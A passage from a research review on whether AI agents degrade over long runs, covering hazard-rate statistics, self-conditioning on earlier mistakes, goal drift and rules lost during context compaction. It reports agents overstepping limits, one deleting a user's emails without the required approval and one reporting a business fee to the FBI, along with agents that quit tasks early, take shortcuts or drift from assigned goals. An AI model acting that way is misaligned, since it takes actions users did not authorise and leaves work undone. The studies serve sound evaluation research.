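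A k below 1 does not show that an agent's judgment holds up during a run. METR's scores record whether a run succeeded, but not when it went wrong. Hamilton's curve derives a hazard rate for the third hour from the difference between success rates on shorter and longer tasks. Those are different tasks, and even tasks that take people the same time vary in difficulty.

Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the average hazard rate fall, because the hard ones fail early and leave mostly easy ones. This can happen even if every agent is tiring. Suppose an agent starts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Its chance of failing at the first step is 1% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, an average of 10.5%. As the agent tires, these chances rise to 1.5% and 30% by the eleventh step. Most of the hard tasks have failed by then, so the average across the remaining tasks is below 10.5%.

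| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still going at step 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hazard rate at step 1 | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Still going at step 11 | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Hazard rate at step 11 | 1.5% | 30% | 3.3% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the agent was becoming much more reliable. Ord raised a milder version of this problem in a 2025 footnote, noting that if each task has a constant hazard rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the average rate will still fall.

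METR's tasks are probably mixed in this way, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks near its time horizon and always failed at others.

The human results also suggest that a low k does not mean an absence of fatigue. People have a lower k than any agent, so if it did, people would tire less than software does. Their lower k more likely arises because METR pools people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. Ord notes that such a mixture would produce a falling hazard rate even if each person's rate were constant.

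METR's data are therefore weak evidence for or against fatigue. They do count against very strong fatigue, because an agent that reliably failed after a certain amount of work would show a steep drop in success on longer tasks, however mixed the tasks were. But as the example shows, they can't rule out a 50% rise in the hazard rate.

### Mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes

Experiments can avoid this problem by making every step equally hard. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

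The models nevertheless soon made mistakes. When they had to answer without any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about an even chance of completing 69 turns without one.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on, even though the later turns were no harder than the first. Sinha's team scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so an early error did not automatically lower the later scores. If the total should have been 50 but the model had written 40, and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as correct.

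The team suspected two causes: the lengthening conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they wrote the models artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so only the share of wrong answers differed.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rate did rise, which is consistent with context rot. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when the history was correct. But all the models, large and small, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history grew, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue text in the likeliest way,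 and more mistakes are a likely continuation of a history full of them.

Unlike fatigue, which can set in after a flawless shift, this decline is triggered by earlier mistakes. In the large models, 99 correct turns caused almost no decline. The models had not even done the earlier work, since the researchers wrote the history. Removing the history reduced the effect, as rest might for a person, but it also removed the mistakes.

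Self-conditioning also cannot explain an agent's first mistake, because the history contains no mistakes before then. It therefore does not affect the success rate on tasks where any error means failure. It matters when an agent can still recover, because it makes further errors more likely just when the agent needs to notice and repair the first one.

Earlier mistakes do not seem to make reasoning models more likely to make new ones. When Sinha's team tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the right result, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers.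 Asking ordinary models to reason in steps did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes, and asking them to check their answers removed only part of it.

The evidence that models can avoid self-conditioning comes from one family of models on one simple task. In agent work, an earlier mistake may persist in a file or program as well as in the conversation, and a model has to build on that work even if it ignores its old answers. The team also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping.

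Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% reliability, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If any error ruined the sum and errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,750 steps. The results for these 2025 models may not carry over to work in which each step depends on the last, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them separately. But they show that the case for inevitable exhaustion after a few dozen steps is weak.

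### Ten thousand short runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the most direct claim that agents' hazard rates rise. It reports 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps. In three of the four kinds of task, the model was given a series of operations to carry out: updating account balances, tracking a variable through assignments or editing a short string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each link and reveal the next.

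The models are old and weak by current standards. They include Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The largest is DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning that helped R1. The tasks do have the advantage of known answers and steps that resemble one another.

Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but this doesn't show that the hazard rate rises, as Mittal concludes. The hazard rate is the chance that a run which has not yet failed will fail at the next step, whereas these averages seem to include the steps after a failure, from which Mittal says agents rarely recover. An agent with a constant 2% chance of making its first mistake at each step, which then gets everything wrong, would average 90% accuracy over the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 60% over the last ten, although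 its hazard rate never changes. Mittal also finds that the first error typically comes about a third of the way through a run, which is early for an agent whose judgment declines over the run.

The hidden chain provides better evidence. The table covers the four models that still succeeded more than 90% of the time at four steps. The last column squares the success rate at eight steps, which gives the success rate expected at 16 steps if the hazard rate is the same over the second eight steps as over the first.

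| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Expected at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-72B did far worse at 16 steps than they would have with the same chance of failure at every step. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed earlier, between four and eight steps. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse than a constant failure rate predicts, but this could be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 runs.

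The hazard rate does seem to rise here, on steps that should be equally hard, but the cause is unclear. In 21% of all runs the model wrote output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks. A limit on the length of a run could also produce a sudden collapse. Some models did not show this pattern. The smallest Llama model failed even at two steps, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps (33%) than at four (7%). Across all the tasks, a constant hazard rate fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

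Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the context caused the decline in success, using the three kinds of task that give the model the operations. Some runs kept the full conversation. Others had the same number of turns but a shortened history, with the current state carried forward. In a third version, the model received all the operations in a single prompt. The full conversation gave the best results at every length. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full conversation, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with the single prompt.

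Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not. Shortening the history is a poor test of this because it also removes some of the agent's own earlier work, which Mittal describes as the agent losing the scaffold of its earlier reasoning. The result is a useful warning against crude truncation, but a long context could still be harmful if the agent needed none of the deleted text. The tasks had at most 32 short operations, so their contexts were also probably much shorter than those in most studies of context rot.

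The runs with everything in one prompt are more informative about fatigue. A model given all the operations at once, even 32 of them, took only one turn, but its success fell about as steeply with the number of operations as when a model took a turn for each. The number of operations that had to go right seems to matter more than the number of turns the model had taken.

Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. The paper reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and, assuming every step has the same chance of success, derives a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 per step would give about 2% at eight steps and practically zero at 100. No other single figure fits both forecasts, since 42% at eight steps requires about 90% per step and 24% at 100 steps requires about 98.6%.

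The paper argues that the hazard rate rises, but its forecasts imply a steep fall, from about 10% per step over the first eight steps to about 0.3% between steps 30 and 100. This may be because the forecasts average separate curves for different models and tasks. The most reliable combinations would then dominate the average at long lengths, as the easy tasks did in the two-group example.

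## Records of agents working for hours or days

Tests with a few dozen short steps can't show what happens to an agent that works all day. Records of longer runs are more realistic but harder to interpret, because the work changes along the way. By the fifth hour, an agent has usually made the easy improvements, and its earlier mistakes affect the work that remains. It also knows much more about the problem than at the start.

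### Running a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had each agent run a simulated vending machine business, a job made up of thousands of easy decisions. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, get it loaded into the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had tools for saving and looking up notes.

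The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. These failures usually began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It then treated the error message as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words instead of making them.

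These breakdowns do not look like tiredness. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and the agent was already searching for emergency contacts by message 190. In its best run, it followed the same sensible routine throughout. The difference seems to be whether the agent misread a delivery and failed to recover. When it did, its alarmed messages filled its context and may have prompted more of the same, much as a history of wrong answers made models less accurate in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure but, hundreds of messages later, reread an old email, noticed the date and recovered.

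Tool use fell as the simulated months passed, most noticeably after about day 120. For the two best models, Backlund and Petersson attribute the drop mainly to the shrinking number of runs still going, so it is weaker evidence of falling effort than it looks. However, o3-mini did spend long periods mostly waiting for the next day.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents failed because their memory filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token memory filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that a growing context could not be the whole explanation. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.8. Even that would be weak evidence that full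 memory causes failure, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit in fewer days.

Other results support the paper's conclusion better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full and its context had stopped growing. GPT-4o mini declined even with a memory of 10,000 tokens and did worse with 60,000, so a longer context may have been harmful without triggering the failures.

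Newer models have been tested on a harder version of the business, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary, lists average final balances of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4, and reports that the top models kept up their tool use "without degradation" over runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the others because rivals affect prices and sales.

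All these balances are far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs, which made the test, thinks a strong human strategy could earn. The gap does not show that the agents' judgment declines over time, because an agent that overpaid its suppliers all year would also end with little money.

### Shorter responses over six hours

The clearest record of falling effort comes from *Humanize MLE Agents* (October 2026). Six models each worked on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive modeling contests. An agent had up to six hours per competition, and the researchers ran the whole set three times. Every model's responses became much shorter.

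| Model | Tokens per response, hours 0–2 | Tokens per response, hours 3–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,008 | 555 | −45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 658 | 389 | −41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,138 | 696 | −38.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 337 | 214 | −36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 586 | 390 | −33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 682 | 479 | −29.8% |

There is little sign that the work also got worse. Claude Opus 5's responses shrank the most, yet it won the most medals, in 72.4% of its attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's shrank the least and it won the fewest, in 33.3%. Opus might have won even more if its responses had stayed their original length.

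Later work may need less thought. At the start, an agent has to understand the competition and choose an approach. Hours later, it may spend much of its time checking whether a training job has finished, which takes a few words. According to the study, an agent should instead reason more as improvements become harder to find. That is reasonable for decisions about what to try next, but the averages also include every routine check, so repeated checks on a slow job lower them. Agents could also finish early, so the later hours cover a different mix of competitions.

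There was also less left to gain later in a session. In eleven set-ups that the researchers analysed, the first five experiments produced about 98% of a session's improvement on average, although sessions often went on longer.

The study's remedy was to have two models from different companies take turns. They shared files, but each turn lasted at most five experiments, and the next model started with an empty context. In the last 15 minutes, the model that had not produced the latest entry reviewed all the entries and chose one to submit. In hours 3–5, the pairs' output per response was 86.4% of what it had been in hours 0–2, compared with 60.7% for the same models working alone. The best pair, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, won medals in 78.2% of attempts when Opus went first. Across the six pairings tested, a pair's medal rate was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than the average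 of its two models working alone.

This resembles recovery after a break, but the arrangement changed the model and session length as well as the context, and it added a final review. In one set of 450 attempts, the review alone raised the number of medals from 311 to 319, or about 1.8 percentage points. The study did not test the most informative alternative, in which a model hands its work to a fresh copy of itself, so the improvement could come from a clean context or from a second model finding what the first had missed.

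The researchers varied the length of the turns and found some evidence against the idea that the agents needed rest. They paired GPT-5.6-sol with Kimi K3, and GPT went first.

| Longest turn allowed | Attempts winning a medal |
|---|---|
| 1 experiment | 65.3% |
| 3 experiments | 66.7% |
| 5 experiments | 70.7% |
| No limit | 77.3% |

More frequent fresh starts did not help when GPT-5.6-sol went first, as they should have if long sessions made the agents perform worse. This may be because GPT-5.6-sol is stronger than Kimi K3 and got more than 80% of the working time when there was no limit. When Kimi K3 went first, a limit of five experiments raised the medal rate from 56.0% to 66.7%. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

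The study's individual cases allow a comparison within the same model. In a competition on predicting volcanic eruptions, a model took over again from its partner five times. Four of those times, its responses were 1.6 to 3.6 times as long as they had been just before it handed over. A model with an empty context has to read the files and work out what its partner did, so its first responses should be long even without the kind of recovery a tired worker might show. Models could also make progress without longer responses. In a competition on locating smartphones by satellite, Kimi K3's responses were shorter after it took over again than before it handed over, yet it reduced the error from 5.36 to 2.77 and won a bronze medal.

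In a much longer run, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took turns speeding up a program for 48 hours and found their best version after about 34 and a half hours. This shows that agents with regular resets can still make progress on the second day, but the researchers selected this run, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Agents that analyse data also take fewer steps per user request as a session goes on. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports that the average fell by 4.3 steps between the early and late parts of a task. It attributes the drop to agents exploring the data and writing code at first, then relying on what they have built. This saves effort but also reduces checking, so early errors can survive.

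*LongDS-Bench* also tested a reset partway through tasks. The reset helped where the agent was otherwise doing badly and hurt where it was doing well, which makes sense because a reset removes good work as well as bad. However, the researchers sorted the tasks by the agent's accuracy without a reset. An agent that did badly on a task through bad luck would probably do better on a second attempt, and a lucky one would probably do worse, so some of the pattern would appear even if resets had no effect.

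### Giving up on long searches

Shorter responses are an ambiguous sign, but giving up on a question the agent could have answered is clearly a failure. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that had up to 100 turns to answer difficult research questions, such as finding an aircraft's serial number from clues about its history. They looked at what they call "inconclusive search failures", in which the agent either said it could not find the answer or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubts.

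On BrowseComp, a hard set of web-search questions, 53% of attempts by Qwen3.5-397B and 58% of those by GLM-4.7 ended this way. Xia and colleagues report that the average attempt used less than half of the model's context window, about 58,000 of roughly 256,000 tokens for Qwen and 67,000 of roughly 200,000 for GLM.

Inconclusive failures became more common as attempts grew longer. They were also common among unsuccessful attempts at questions that the same model usually got right, so the pattern may not be fully explained by hard questions taking longer and defeating more agents. Among GLM-4.7's attempts of similar length, inconclusive failures were generally more common when the reasoning showed more dead ends. Among its attempts with a similar share of dead ends, they were generally more common when the attempt was longer.

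The most informative experiment deleted parts of the agent's history while keeping its latest three turns. Deleting the old search results raised Qwen's average from 22 to 41 turns per BrowseComp question, partly because it had to repeat lost work. Deleting its old reasoning instead increased its context to about 72,000 tokens. Yet both changes reduced inconclusive failures overall. If effort had tired the agents, they should have given up more often after more turns. The content of the history seems to matter more than the amount of work or text.

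Deleting all but the latest turns almost eliminated these failures, but many agents then never finished. Telling agents to keep searching had almost no effect. With up to two such prompts per attempt, GLM's rate on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of managing the context. The table shows several of them for Qwen on BrowseComp.

| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | Unfinished | Tool calls |
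|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
| Summarise the history at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns only | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 41 |
| Last three turns, plus summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 47 |
| Delegate searches to other agents, which report back | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

Summarising cut inconclusive failures by 51 points but raised correct answers by only about 12. Most of the other attempts that would have ended inconclusively never finished instead. So some agents had given up too early, but many were far from an answer. The agents with shorter histories also made two to three times as many tool calls, so part of their success came from searching more. Xia and colleagues therefore describe context management as a way to make a model use more computation on a question.

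The best method depended on the model. Delegating worked best for Qwen, but for GLM-4.7 it had the worst average of the seven methods across three sets of questions.

Starting over also worked well. The researchers had Qwen attempt each BrowseComp question eight times and took the most common answer, which was correct 52.7% of the time. This rose to 62.3% when they first discarded the attempts in which the agent gave up or expressed doubts. The doubts were often justified, so they are useful to anyone checking an agent's work.

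### Context anxiety

Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in 2025 that this model also stopped work early. It took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, though it usually had more room left than it estimated.

Cognition addressed this by making the context window look bigger. It switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but never used more than 200,000 tokens, and the model stopped rushing. This was an engineering fix, not a controlled experiment, but it moved the apparent limit without changing how much work the agent could do or how much text it could see. Fatigue should depend on the work already done, but Sonnet 4.5's rushing seemed to depend more on how much room appeared to be left, which the model underestimated.

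The same explanation fits Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 on programming jobs lasting several hours. The model needed full resets because compaction shortens the agent's history without clearing it. The resets made the system slower and more complicated, used extra tokens and depended on good handover notes.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so the engineer responsible for the harness removed the resets. Agents then built whole applications in one continuous session with automatic compaction. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into separate stages for each feature. Because the habit mostly disappeared from one model to the next, it can't be an unavoidable result of long work.

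Remedies can also go out of date as models improve. *Humanize MLE Agents* compared DeepSeek's own harness with three specialised ones on 16 Kaggle competitions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a specialised harness called ScienceFlow raised the medal rate from 16.7% to 25.0%. With the newer V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's own harness reached 77.1% and ScienceFlow 68.8%, even though ScienceFlow had four times as long. Resets that help one model may similarly interrupt its successor for no benefit.

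### Experience carried from one task to the next

A long session can also help an agent perform better. People learn as they work, even while they tire, and an agent's history contains working code and useful discoveries as well as clutter. Most benchmarks start a new session for each task, so they don't measure the benefits or harms of carrying that history forward.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared the two arrangements directly. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, mostly with 30 minutes for each. In one version, the agent kept its session and files throughout. In the other, the same model started each problem afresh. The main measure rewards agents for finding good solutions early:

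U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ R(t) dt

R(t) is the score of the best solution found by time t, and B is the time allowed. Suppose two agents both finish with a score of 80 on a 30-minute problem. An agent that reaches 80 after 3 minutes gets 72 on this measure, while one that reaches it after 12 minutes gets 48.

All five agents did better on it when they kept their session, by 3 points for GPT-5.4 and by about 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3. But the advantage faded within each problem. The continuing agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, and by 1.2 at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final results, by 7.6 points. The final results of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were slightly worse than with fresh starts.

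Most of the benefit came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3, for instance, produced its first working solution about nine minutes sooner when it could build on earlier work. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, every continuing agent improved its solution less than its fresh counterpart did. This could be a small sign of declining effort, but an agent that starts with a better solution also has less room to improve it.

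The order of the problems is more informative, because fatigue should shrink a continuing agent's advantage from one problem to the next. But on the artificial problems, four of the five agents had a larger average advantage on every later problem than on the first, when neither version had any experience to draw on. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, and sessions in the standard set-up lasted at most two and a half hours, so a decline could still set in over a full day.

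Experience also misled some agents. They applied lessons from one problem to another where those lessons did not hold, or replaced a sound solution with one that fitted the practice data too closely. In a separate test, each agent started with an empty context but received notes from earlier work. Compared with notes from an unrelated project, relevant notes gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed their overall search for good solutions. With relevant notes, the fourth agent, Sonnet 4.6, had a worse first solution but found good solutions faster overall.

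Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a recent paper by Romain Froger and others that turned two established agent tests, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous series of tasks. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as old text, files and mistakes built up. Voss does not say how large the decline was.

The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Qin and colleagues chose related problems, so old work was often worth reusing, and an agent's score on one problem did not depend directly on its answer to the previous one. In the series that Froger and others built, the results of earlier actions carried forward, so a mistake could cause trouble later.

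Froger and others also countered the decline without rest or a reset, by training agents on whole series of tasks instead of one task at a time. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to Voss, this made the agents more reliable in continuous work, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. At least part of the decline therefore seems to come from how models are trained, since those trained only on single tasks have had little chance to learn to handle what their earlier work leaves behind.

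## Whether agents keep to their goals and rules in long sessions

An agent can keep doing its job well while breaking the rules it was given. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models investigated a simulated website fault under a list of formatting rules. At the 13th turn, every response from Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number, but 63% also used bullet points, which the rules forbade. Checking only for the incident number would have missed these violations.

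A lapse like this can have several causes, and only some of them resemble fatigue:

- A user or the task has pushed the agent towards a different goal.
- The agent is copying earlier conduct in its context.
- The rule is still in the context but has less influence.
- The rule has left the context, usually because a summary omitted it.

### Pressure towards a different goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent traded stocks quarter by quarter, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It also received news articles and emails that gave reasons to pursue the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. For example, an agent minimising emissions might read that a pension fund needed higher returns.

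The score compares the agent's purchases with those of the same model in a run without pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, and φ_e is the share when it was. If φ_b is 80% and φ_e is 60%, the drift is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift over 30 quarters was between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents minimising emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents maximising profits. At 0.93, an agent puts almost none of its money where its goal requires. Drift was minimal when the instructions also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one. A fund manager told to maximise profits might reasonably think that clients' other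 wishes still count, so part of the drift probably came from a sensible reading of a vague instruction.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue profits temporarily, notice when the fund had reached a target and then return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens, though in the worst cases it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks.

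Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* with five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With very explicit instructions, all five showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini again drifted. The newer models' resistance showed no sign of weakening, unlike in ego depletion, the claimed counterpart in human fatigue.

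The same team built a hospital version, in which the agent was told to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to rank them by medical need instead. Most of the newer models again kept to their instructions. Many people would want a triage nurse to disobey such an instruction, so goal drift measures obedience rather than good judgment.

### Copying earlier conduct

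The newer models did much worse when they took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of one such 30-quarter run and had them continue for 10 more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal when run without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal.

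Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Some of the drift was a failure to reverse earlier purchases. In the version with a change of goal, models often invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. In the hospital task, where the agent only had to reorder a queue, nearly all the models recovered.

Fatigue does not pass from one worker to another in this way. A nurse starting a shift may continue a colleague's bad plan, but reading the notes does not make the nurse tired. The theory of decision fatigue predicts that people will fall back on habit, which looks similar, but these models had made no earlier decisions of their own.

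Models can also follow their own past behavior too closely. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 quarters so that its goal was low emissions instead of profit, but didn't announce the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first.

Arike's team tested whether copying or sheer distance from the instructions caused drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one equally long message repeating a single token, drift was mostly much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with gibberish, drift increased with the amount used. They concluded that copying mattered more, but called the second result only suggestive. Both tests have weaknesses, because a model can probably ignore a repeated token more easily than ordinary text, and an agent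 that copies gibberish cannot place orders, which counts as drift even if its goal has not changed.

Copying earlier replies can also help a model. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, gives models histories with no errors in the earlier replies. Scores stayed about the same as the number of turns increased, and models followed instructions as well or better when the user's recordings were longer. The conversations were short for modern models, but the result fits what Sinha and colleagues found when they gave large models error-free histories.

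### Rules that lose influence while still in the context

The lapse most like human fatigue is when an agent stops applying a rule that is still in its context. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, looked for this in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The rules, such as not using any pronouns, came from real users' requests, and a response passed only if it obeyed every rule in force.

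When 11 models were given a single rule at the start, their average pass rate fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules at the start and by 63% when the three were added one at a time. The pass rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12% with a single rule but by 40% when rules were added one at a time. If a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, so it may sometimes have dropped the rule itself.

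When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, models followed the new rule about as well as they had followed the first one at the start, even after 40 turns. If the models had become generally tired, they should have followed the new rule badly too. This result doesn't rule out general fatigue on its own, because a new instruction might restore a model's performance, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's watchers. But adding a rule did not restore compliance with the existing ones. The pass rate dropped with each addition and soon fell below that of models given all three rules at the start.

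After each replacement, the pass rate often fell faster than it had at the beginning. The models may have been copying answers written under the old rule, which by then filled the conversation.

Gamage's experiment suggests that agents keep following requirements better than prohibitions as a session goes on. The agent read eight formatting rules at turn 2 and had to write a report between turns 5 and 25. With descriptions of 20 extra tools in the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the report came at turn 5 and 33% of the time when it came at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Two of the three other models with comparable data also broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke either.

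Gamage attributes this to the rules receiving less attention as text accumulates, but the experiment did not measure the models' attention directly. A simpler explanation is that a required phrase appears in every earlier response, which reminds the agent to use it again. Obeying a prohibition adds no such reminder, and once the agent has broken it, the history contains an example of doing so.

Failures became more common as the context grew, but the number of turns had no clear effect of its own, which suggests that the added text caused the failures rather than the amount of work. In the two models for which Gamage also tested neutral tool descriptions of similar length, most of the harm came from the content of the extra text rather than its length. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that the results might differ for prohibitions on revealing passwords or private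 data.

### Rules lost in summaries

Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, imagines an agent that checks a company's records for days and loses its rules on day nine. In the scenario, auditors discover the damage weeks later. The article, a guest post on VentureBeat, includes no measurements. One detail is doubtful because the rules are in the system prompt, the standing instructions that many harnesses keep intact during compaction. Rules that arrive later, in a user's message or a document, are more likely to be lost.

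Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that compaction caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system prompt and the harness preserved it, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule came in a user's message.

In Chen's main experiment, seven models received a rule, did some unrelated work and then were asked to do something that would break the rule, such as email a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy forbade external emails. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After one compaction, which replaced the history with a summary, they broke the rule 30% of the time. Chen had other models judge whether the summaries in 81 sessions had kept the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where the summary had kept it, and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

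Two further tests show that the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never after Chen added the rule back to the same summary. It also broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries, but 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen argues that length alone did no harm, because GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. That context is too short to show much about agents that work for hours.

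The summaries were also unusually short. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of them included the rule and agents broke it 7% of the time. With a limit of 15 words, 23% included it and agents broke it 28% of the time. Compaction increased violations most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data, rose by only 6 points. Models have learned many of those norms in training, so following them does not depend on the context.

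Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a case closer to Anand's story in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those 30. Across all 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails in 37% of those where the summary omitted the rule and 8% of those where the summary kept it.

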